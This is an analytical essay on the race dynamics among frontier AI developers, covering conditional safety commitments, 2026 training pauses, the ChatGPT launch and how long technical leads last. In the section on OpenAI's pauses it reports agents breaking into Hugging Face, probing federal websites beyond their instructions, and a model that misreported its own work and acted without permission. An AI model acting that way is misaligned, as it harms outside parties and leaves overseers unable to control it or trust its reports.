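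A company that stays ahead to gain influence also speeds up the field, as Amodei partly admits. If it can keep its influence only by staying ahead, it can never use that influence to show that a company can slow down without losing too much. It can still use its influence to lobby for rules that bind everyone.

### Fear of a rival's dominance

A few months' delay might matter much more if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. The first company to reach that point could pull further ahead each month, and one that had paused might never catch up. Fear of permanent defeat is enough to lower the payoff S that a company expects from pausing alone, regardless of how long a lead would actually last.

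According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors in its October filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Mowshowitz also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also warns there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports for Fortune in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

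Companies list every danger they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so a warning about competition is weak evidence of how likely a company is to lose. The business plan is better evidence because it describes what Anthropic intends to do. Weeks later, Amodei proposed a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The plan and the proposal are compatible if Anthropic wants a limit on everyone but won't accept one on itself alone. The payoffs R > P and P > S would give it those preferences.

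Some of the feared rivals are not subject to American law. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. A domestic law that bound every American developer would therefore remove only part of this pressure.

The heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down by itself without help from regulators, according to Semafor. This belief is convenient for them, because a company that says it has no choice doesn't have to defend what it does. Their written commitments are more informative, because they set out when each company expects to stop holding back.

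### Commitments that depend on rivals

Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation when it removed the commitment to pause from its safety policy in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July 8 has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
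|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong case that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed to do so |
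| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the case that matters most for P > S, in which a careless competitor is close behind or ahead. Anthropic does not commit to delaying in that case. It says it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and added a clarification to this effect in April, but it remains free to decide at the time.

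Both of Anthropic's commitments to delay take effect only with a "highly capable" model. Anthropic defines this as one that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that helps to roughly double the pace of AI progress. The second commitment also requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive or careless company would release Anthropic from it.

If Anthropic would keep these commitments, its payoffs are those of a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because it would hold back when it was confident that everyone else was being careful. But such a promise is easy to make while its conditions are far from being met. Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears, in which a responsible developer pauses and careless ones go on, "has not yet arisen". So it dropped its commitment to pause because of a loss it expected but had not suffered.

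The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to use its rivals as an excuse. If the industry's risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that others are adding to the risk anyway, it must explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to promote regulation. When Anthropic relies heavily on this argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

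OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a different kind of clause. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions:

1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
2. It must say publicly that it is making an adjustment.
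3. It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The third condition is easier to meet when a rival's model already lets people do the same harm. The fourth should prevent a spiral in which each company undercuts the last, if it means that OpenAI must stay safer than the company it is responding to. But OpenAI could still lower its standards to just above those of the least careful developer. The clause is easier to apply than Anthropic's promises because it depends on a release, which everyone can see, rather than on what competitors are about to develop. In 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

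### When developers held back alone

In 2026 both companies held something back while their rivals carried on. Anthropic revealed on April 7 that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It kept this model and its stronger successors from general release. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much revenue this cost, but the company kept growing. It took in more than $11.5 billion between April and June, and by the end of July its revenue was running at over $65 billion a year. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead "at many points", but outsiders can do little to check this.

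OpenAI's restraint went further because it affected training. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models meant for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, gives two reasons for the slowdown. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and there was early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, at which the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* appeared the next day, although smaller runs continued.

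OpenAI halted training again in the last week of September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the halt came hours after the company disclosed that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. OpenAI also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again. Training resumed on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so this halt lasted about a week at most.

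During that week OpenAI also cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) writes in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking for permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI moved on to improving the safety of later, more capable models.

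| What the company held back | For how long | Did development continue? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview: general release | No general release; stronger successors also restricted | Yes | No public figure; revenue kept growing |
| OpenAI, summer: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Only in part | Delay to later releases; extra computing for monitoring |
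| OpenAI, September: training of its most advanced models | About a week at most | No, for the most advanced models | No public figure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: release | Permanently | Yes, after the halt in training | Sales between October and the next model's release |

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. Liu reports that Altman said the summer's pause would affect later releases, though not the next one. There is no sign that OpenAI lost ground straight away, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against it in the third quarter, when OpenAI paused twice. But a pause in training affects sales only when the delayed models would have come out, so the third quarter is too early to show the full effect.

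Outsiders also have trouble telling a safety pause from a bad training run. Liu reports that some people online suspected OpenAI of using safety as an excuse for a disappointing run or as marketing. GPT-6.1 Astra's greater ability counts somewhat against this suspicion, though the evidence of that ability also comes from OpenAI.

Two of the four cases, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, concern only release, so they don't contradict the claim that racing is the dominant strategy in development. OpenAI's pauses in training contradict the simplest form of that claim. If any restraint against a racing rival were worse than racing, OpenAI would not have paused at all.

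OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop, though. Its agents had attacked another company, and it eventually told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Further incidents could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and government action. A model that misleads users about what it has done is also a poor product. A short pause can be in a company's own interest, whatever its rivals do, when the company would suffer much of the harm from racing. It has less reason to pause over a risk that would fall mainly on other people.

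The length of a pause also matters, which a table with only two moves cannot show. In the first week, a company may close an obvious security hole and lose little. By the twentieth week, it may have lost customers and its place at the frontier, while each further week of safety work prevents less harm. A company acting alone will end its pause when another week would do it more harm than good. It might want a longer pause if its rivals paused too, because it would then lose fewer customers. So the companies can face a prisoner's dilemma over the later weeks even if each would pause for the first two weeks on its own.

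OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold after the two-week pause ended, which makes it the closest thing in 2026 to a test of those later weeks. But OpenAI meanwhile continued smaller runs and prepared to release its next model.

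## Did the launch of ChatGPT end restraint at Google and Anthropic?

In the autumn of 2022, Google and Anthropic each had a working chatbot that they had not fully released. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, and less than four months later both companies had released their own chatbots. Amodei has compared the choice he faced at Anthropic to the prisoner's dilemma, but the dates fit other explanations at least as well. Both companies had held back release, but there is no sign that either slowed development.

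### What Google held back, and why

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design that current chatbots are built on. In early 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot meant to talk about anything. The team behind it wanted a limited release, like the one OpenAI had given its early model GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that 9to5Google (2023) summarised.

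LaMDA, which Google announced in May 2021, was a much larger system of the same kind. Google hoped to use it in its search engine, voice assistant and office software. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, put the computation used to train the largest version at 3.55 × 10²³ operations, compared with 3.14 × 10²³ for OpenAI's GPT-3. A company holding back development would not have trained a model on that scale.

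The LaMDA results also gave Google genuine reasons to hesitate. When LaMDA made claims about the world, known sources supported only 73.2 percent of its responses. When it played Mount Everest for paid testers in an experiment on educational uses, about 30 percent of its responses contained facts that could not be traced to a source. Extra training made its answers safer, but they remained well below the standard of the paid workers Google compared them with. Testers who tried to provoke bad answers mostly found common faults and missed rare ones. Thoppilan and colleagues called their system a recipe for later products and "not the final version".

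Google let a few outsiders use LaMDA. Several authors tried a writing tool based on it, Fortune (2023) reported, and from August 2022 the public could use a limited version of LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. That summer an engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that LaMDA was sentient. Google replied that LaMDA had been through 11 ethics reviews and that it was taking a "restrained, careful approach", according to Fortune (2022).

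Google's staff gave other reasons too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a reprint of a Washington Post report, draws on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta. The reasons at Google were of three kinds:

- **Safety.** Chatbots often got facts wrong and changed their answers when a user reworded the question. A single answer from Google would carry more authority than a page of links.
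- **Reputation.** Some employees were frustrated that Google never turned its best technology into products, for fear of the publicity if a model showed bias. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in less than a day, after users provoked it into praising Hitler.
- **Revenue.** A single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of results, and Google might be liable if the answer was harmful or plagiarised.

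Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* gives most weight to the last two. By its account, years of controversy had made executives wary that public demonstrations could hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising.

These motives are hard to separate while they all favour holding a model back. A racist answer, for example, hurts the person who reads it and embarrasses the company that produced it. The motives conflict only when commercial interest starts to favour release while the safety problems remain, as happened in December 2022.

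### The first Claude

Anthropic wrote on March 8, 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. Time reported that training ended in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT launched. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, so it held the model back for between seven months and a year.

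In 2023 Anthropic said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating them. It had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei later put more emphasis on rivals, telling Time in 2024 that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He said of the decision to wait, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but "it's not totally clear-cut".

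By February 2026 he sounded surer. He said on a podcast, NDTV reported, that Anthropic had feared it would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. He said Anthropic felt free to release its chatbot once another company had released one, and "probably the world gained a few months". He called the delay "very commercially expensive" and thought Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it.

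These accounts are compatible. A company that only wants to avoid advancing the public frontier can release a model as soon as others have caught up with it. But the accounts all come from Anthropic, which gains from a reputation for caution, and outsiders cannot check how ready the first Claude was for ordinary users. Amodei's estimate of a few months is a guess about what rivals would have done. Since ChatGPT arrived soon after Claude was ready, Anthropic could hardly have delayed the race by much more than a few months.

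### From ChatGPT to Google DeepMind

OpenAI did not expect much from the launch. Willison (2023) quotes an account in The Atlantic of a betting pool in which employees guessed how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president said that ChatGPT reached a million users within five days.

Google's alarm became public within a month of ChatGPT's launch. On December 22, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) relayed a New York Times story that Google had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search engine. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned for emergency meetings, and the company hoped to show more than 20 new products, according to Ars Technica's *Fearing ChatGPT, Google enlists founders Brin and Page in AI fight*. Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten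 its reviews of potential harms. In public, its executives still urged caution. Curry (2022), in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*, quotes senior vice president James Manyika on the "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" of the technology.

On February 2, 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that LaMDA would soon be part of the search engine (Fortune, 2023). Four days later Google announced Bard, a chatbot powered by LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and on February 8 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value. Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine with an OpenAI chatbot the day before, so investors may have been punishing Google for being behind rather than for carelessness, as is sometimes thought.

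Anthropic released Claude on March 14, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4, and Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain a week later. On April 20 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, which it said would speed up its progress. By then the rivalry had changed Google's research practices as well as its products. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* describes how Google tightened its rules on publishing papers about language models after the code red. It also reports unease among staff about the lower standards Google had applied in launching Bard.

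### Four explanations

Four explanations of the episode make different claims about the time before the launch.

| Explanation | Before ChatGPT | Why the other two then released |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | A company releases its chatbot as soon as it can | Releasing was the better choice all along |
| Stag hunt | A company holds back while it expects its rivals to | It no longer expected them to |
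| Discovery of demand | A company holds back because a chatbot seems to be worth little | Chatbots turned out to be worth a lot |
| Little restraint for safety's sake | A company holds back for commercial reasons | The commercial reasons changed |

The simplest version of the argument, a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which releasing is always the better choice, fails for both companies because both waited. Google waited three years from Meena to Bard, and Anthropic waited months to release a product that it believed could make it well known.

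A repeated prisoner's dilemma fits better. Suppose that releasing first earns a developer 5 for one period, after which its rivals follow and everyone gets 1 per period, while holding back together earns each developer 3 per period. Both choices yield 6 over two periods, but over three, holding back yields 9 and releasing first yields 7. A developer with these payoffs would wait if it expected its rivals to wait for at least three periods, and would release as soon as one of them did. Anthropic says it did much the same, and in this model its reason for waiting would be the fear of starting an arms race.

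Amodei told Time that the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones. Anthropic's loss of the consumer lead is evidence for this, if by "reward" he means money. It doesn't show that Anthropic's payoff for defecting alone (T) was greater than its payoff for mutual cooperation (R), because a payoff includes everything a company wants, and in the summer of 2022 Anthropic chose to forgo the money.

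The same facts fit a stag hunt. If Anthropic preferred that nobody release a powerful chatbot, it would hold back while it thought others might do the same, and give up once OpenAI had gone ahead. But the companies had no assurance of each other's restraint for the launch to destroy. The three had no agreement, and OpenAI had been releasing its latest models quickly for years, so a rival had little reason to expect it to stop. A delay can also reassure other companies only if they know about it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied how AI companies and governments can make their intentions believable through costly signals, meaning statements or actions that leave them worse off if they don't follow through. Anthropic lost something by waiting, but it had not publicly promised its rivals that it would continue.

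Google's behaviour is a bigger problem for the stag hunt interpretation. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot and left it up even after it made racist comments. If Google had been holding back only because it expected others to do the same, the release should have worried it. But Google declared no code red until a rival released a chatbot that people wanted to use. The public mostly ignored BlenderBot, which Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later called boring "because it was made safe".

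The launch of ChatGPT revealed much more about demand, which OpenAI's own staff had underestimated at least tenfold, than about what the technology could do. OpenAI had already been selling access to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told the Washington Post that the technology was not necessarily better than what Google and Meta had. Google's chatbot was far enough along that The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* could test it on the same questions as ChatGPT before Google launched it.

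News about demand can end restraint, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Google would lose 3 in embarrassment and advertising by releasing a chatbot, and expects to gain only 1. Holding back is then its dominant strategy, meaning it does better that way whatever its rivals do. Now suppose Google learns that it will lose 6 if a rival has a popular chatbot and it has none. Faced with such a rival, Google would lose 6 by holding back but only 2 by releasing, so it releases.

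With these numbers, Google would still prefer that nobody had a chatbot, and it wouldn't release one if it were sure its rivals wouldn't, so the game has become a stag hunt. But if demand is so high that a company alone in the market would gain more than the 3 it loses, T rises above R and the game can become a prisoner's dilemma. So even if Google changed course because of demand, that doesn't establish which game the companies have been playing since.

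ChatGPT also made it clearer that holding back a release can slow development. A developer that doesn't release its model gives up feedback from users as well as sales. Riedl thought OpenAI had gained a real advantage from two years of using people's ratings of its models' answers to improve them. Noam Shazeer, who helped build LaMDA before leaving to found the chatbot company Character.AI, said engagement rose by more than 30 percent when Character.AI first used feedback from its users.

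Demand explains Anthropic's release of Claude less well. According to Time, Amodei knew in 2022 that releasing Claude could bring Anthropic fame and fortune. If so, he already knew there was a market, though ChatGPT's million users in five days may have surprised him. But Anthropic's finances changed in November 2022, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange through which Sam Bankman-Fried had invested $500 million in Anthropic, went bankrupt. Having lost so large a backer, Anthropic needed customers and new investors, and it might have released Claude the following spring even if ChatGPT had failed.

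### Was it restraint for safety's sake?

Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her over a paper criticising large language models, suggested to the Washington Post that Google had shown little restraint even before ChatGPT. In her view, the people at Google who warned of harm never had any power, and the company was slow because it lacked a business reason to risk its reputation. She said that after ChatGPT, Google might see a threat to its core business and decide that "maybe they should take a risk".

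The speed of the change supports her. Google announced Bard 68 days after the launch of ChatGPT. It probably did not solve LaMDA's accuracy problems in that time, and the green lane and the lower launch standards suggest that it accepted more risk. Lemoine also said that Google had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022. If that is true, Google's restraint was about to end anyway, but he is a single source and had already fallen out with the company when he said this.

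Still, a quick reversal doesn't prove that the earlier concern was insincere. A company can think a chatbot is too unreliable for the public and also think that withholding it protects hardly anyone once millions of people are using a rival's unreliable chatbot. Such a company would rather release alongside its rival than hold back alone (P > S). Google's lower standards count against it more than the release does, because ChatGPT did not make Bard's errors any less harmful to the people who would read them.

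Commercial caution is a poor explanation of Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude, because the company had about 50 employees, no search business to protect and little reputation to lose. If Anthropic wasn't holding Claude back for safety, the most likely alternative is that Claude wasn't ready. The months of internal testing are consistent with either explanation.

The two companies also meant different things by safety. Google worried about false, offensive and biased answers, while Anthropic worried that a race would leave too little time to make later and more dangerous systems safe. The case for a general slowdown depends on catastrophic risk, which only Anthropic's concern resembles, so Google's three years of caution are weak evidence of how a developer behaves when it fears a catastrophe. OpenAI and others also disputed that withholding a chatbot was the safe choice. They argued that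 developers could learn about real harms only by letting the public use a system, once they had dealt with the harms they could predict.

One episode cannot settle which explanation is right, partly because the launch did several things at once. It showed Google and Anthropic that OpenAI would not wait, that people wanted chatbots, and that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes. All four explanations predict that both companies would then release their own, so events after November 2022 hardly help to choose between them. The evidence from before the launch is more useful, and it suggests different explanations for the two companies. Google's conduct fits a mixture of commercial caution and a late discovery of demand. Anthropic's fits a stag hunt or a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The launch did not permanently end Anthropic's willingness to hold back a release, since it withheld Claude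 Mythos Preview in 2026.

To tell those two games apart, we would need to know what Anthropic would have done if it had been certain that no rival would release a chatbot. It never had that certainty, and OpenAI never offered to withdraw ChatGPT if the others stayed out. Even a clear answer would have applied only to releasing models. Google and Anthropic kept developing theirs throughout, so nobody learned in 2022 whether either would have stopped training if its rivals had.

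## Does a technical lead bring lasting commercial advantage?

A developer that races while its rivals hold back gains T − R over what it would have earned by holding back too. This gain depends on how much more a leader earns and how long it stays ahead. ChatGPT's head start lasted less than four months, and by the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic, which had waited, was taking in far more money than OpenAI.

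### What keeps a lead going, and what ends it

A technical lead can fund the next one, because the developer with the best model earns more and buys more computing power to train a better model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 60 percent of its revenue for the quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks the industry. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. But a developer can buy computing power without leading. OpenAI has used investors' money while making large losses, and Google can use its advertising earnings.

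A lead also brings in users, and developers learn from how people rate and correct a model's answers. Distribution helps too, though mostly for companies that were already large. Google can offer a new model to everyone who uses its search engine, whether or not it is the best available.

Customers stay longer if switching is difficult. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it might need six months to replace one of the Chinese models it uses. DoorDash had built that model into a larger system, though, and many customers move much faster. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) cites figures from Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, which give AI models a half-life of six weeks, with most traffic going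 to models less than two months old. Customers who change models may be staying with the same developer, but the figures suggest that a developer can't rely on an old model for long.

Rivals also learn what the leader knows. Google published the design that ChatGPT is built on, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Developers publish less now, but a rival can still learn from a model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, which costs much less than discovering how to produce those outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) notes that the White House warned in April 2026 of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published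 the results of their joint investigation. They concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on capabilities distilled from American models, partly through fraudulent accounts. The chairmen want restrictions on Chinese models, though, and the share of progress that comes from distillation is hard to measure.

Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake. It works only while the leader gives people access to its models. If Chinese developers depend on distillation as heavily as the committees believe, an American developer that held back would slow them down too, and would lose less than it might fear.

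### How far apart are the leading models?

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines tests of coding, scientific reasoning and other work into an Intelligence Index. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the index with 50 points, one more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and two more than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Anthropic soon took first place, the site reported in *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

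By mid-July the top three models (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 from China's Moonshot AI) were still within three points of each other. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) adds that six developers had a model above 50 points, up from two in early June.

Epoch AI's own Capabilities Index shows similar results for the autumn. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 169 points, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A month later, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were tied again at about 174, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

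The ranking depends on the measure used. On Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, Anthropic held the top five places in July. By mid-November, two Google models led, followed by one from Meta, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Arena measures people's preferences, which don't always match what businesses will pay for.

Release dates show how far apart these models were in time. Claude Fable 5 came out in early June. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol was one point behind it at about a third of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). Google's newest model in early September was well behind, with 157 points on Epoch's index. Gemini 4 Argon became publicly available on October 13 and equalled a Claude model that was then about six weeks old. So by the autumn, the three companies'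 best released models ranged from level to about six weeks apart.

A developer can still hold first place for a long time through a series of short leads, as long as it keeps releasing new models. Each of Anthropic's models led only briefly, but the company had the top model on Artificial Analysis' measures in February, in July and at the start of December. Others may have led in between.

### The lag of open-weight models

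The price a developer can charge depends heavily on how far its model is ahead of the best open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Any cloud company can offer such a model, so competition pushes its price down towards the cost of running it.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag as the number of days between the date an open-weight model's parameters became public and the first date a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high.

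| Open-weight model | Parameters public | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Summer 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 4, 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 1, 2026 | 175 days |

These figures show no clear trend. The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so by December 3 the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

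Other estimates of the lag are a little longer. Chinese open-weight models were about four months behind US frontier models, according to a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings*. In cybersecurity, Barry calculated a lag of six to seven months in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Benchmarks may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. When Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports, the open-weight ones struggled even on well-defined tasks.

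The lag also limits what a developer achieves by withholding a model. In September 2026, an American developer reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld in April, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Withholding it may have delayed wide access to that ability by about five months.

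In an internal memo leaked in May 2023, *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, a Google researcher predicted that no company would keep a lasting lead. "Moat" is business slang for lasting protection against competitors. The memo argued that open-source developers were moving faster than the big companies on far smaller budgets, and that people wouldn't pay for a restricted model if free ones were about as good.

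The forecast was right about the technology, since free models have stayed within months of the best, but wrong about revenue. Parekh puts Anthropic's revenue in November 2026 at a rate of $81 billion a year, all of it from models that nobody can download. Well-funded companies such as Moonshot AI and Amazon made the models that came closest, rather than hobbyists working cheaply, as the memo expected.

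The memo may still prove right later. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, but that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic's revenue comes from.

### Who gets the customers and the money

OpenRouter gives software developers access to models from dozens of companies. In December 2025, open-weight models handled 31 percent of its tokens, the word fragments in which companies measure AI use. A year later they handled 78 percent, but closed models still received nearly three quarters of the spending, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). These shares imply that customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models.

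Total spending on OpenRouter grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November. Closed models were losing most of the traffic during that time, but their sales would have risen about sixfold even if they had taken every dollar in January. OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they chose a service that makes it easy to switch models. If a technical lead still earns a high price there, it probably does elsewhere too.

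But spending figures don't capture all of the competition. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and one of them helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. IANS reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid any Chinese developer. The House committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The models may not remain available on the same terms. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

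A frontier developer can charge a high price for a given level of performance only briefly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell 13-fold a year on average. It fell fastest, by 66 percent a quarter, just after a model first reached the score. The paper suggests that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competition and better technology soon remove it. The rate of decline depends on the test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

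The company that undercuts a flagship model is often the one that made it. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that OpenAI model 57 points at $6.24 per task. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched it for roughly 94 cents per task, about 15 percent of the cost. The economist Tabarrok concludes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models threaten the leaders less than they seem to, because the leaders' models are getting cheaper as well as better.

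New flagships have some pricing power. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, although the two scored about the same on the Intelligence Index. But GPT-6 Astra was much better at coding, and the increase only raised its price to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In late November, OpenAI's and Anthropic's top models again had the same list prices.

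The gap between the companies' revenues has changed too quickly to reflect a lasting advantage. Anthropic took in about 70 percent more than OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. Parekh puts OpenAI on course for annualized revenue of about $70 billion by late November, which would leave Anthropic only 16 percent ahead. The companies calculate annualized revenue differently, so the comparison is rough, but Anthropic seems to have lost much of its commercial lead in about five months.

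OpenAI's position with consumers has lasted longer. If Amodei is right that Anthropic gave up the consumer lead by waiting in 2022, a head start of a few months was still an advantage more than three years later. But most people who use AI every day pay nothing for it, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue anyway.

A technical lead has not brought large, secure profits so far either. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic had just managed two profitable quarters in a row.

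### Why a short lead cuts both ways

A short lead reduces the reward for getting ahead, but it also leaves a developer little time to spare. If the developer with the best model earns an extra $1 billion a month until a rival matches it, a two-month lead is worth $2 billion and a 24-month lead is worth $24 billion.

Suppose the leader delays its model by three months for safety work and the rival doesn't. With a 24-month lead, the leader gives up $3 billion and keeps $21 billion. With a two-month lead, it loses all $2 billion, and the rival then leads for a month. A developer with the shorter lead therefore has a stronger reason to refuse the delay, even though it had much less to gain from leading.

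Short leads bring less advantage, which lowers T − R, the gain from racing while others hold back. They also leave a developer less slack, which raises P − S, the loss from holding back alone. Evidence that leads are short therefore improves the prospects for an agreement to slow down, because cheating would bring less, but makes it less likely that one developer will slow down alone.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were only a year or less behind the frontier. It concludes that a company would find it hard to keep a market advantage unless it kept improving its models or offered something else, such as better integration with customers' other software. A developer that makes its money from services around the model has more room for restraint, because its income depends less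 on improving the model quickly.

### Could self-improving AI make the next lead permanent?

All of this evidence comes from a time when people did most of the research. If AI takes over that work, and the leader's better model builds its successor faster than rivals can build theirs, the short leads of the past will be a poor guide to how long future leads last.

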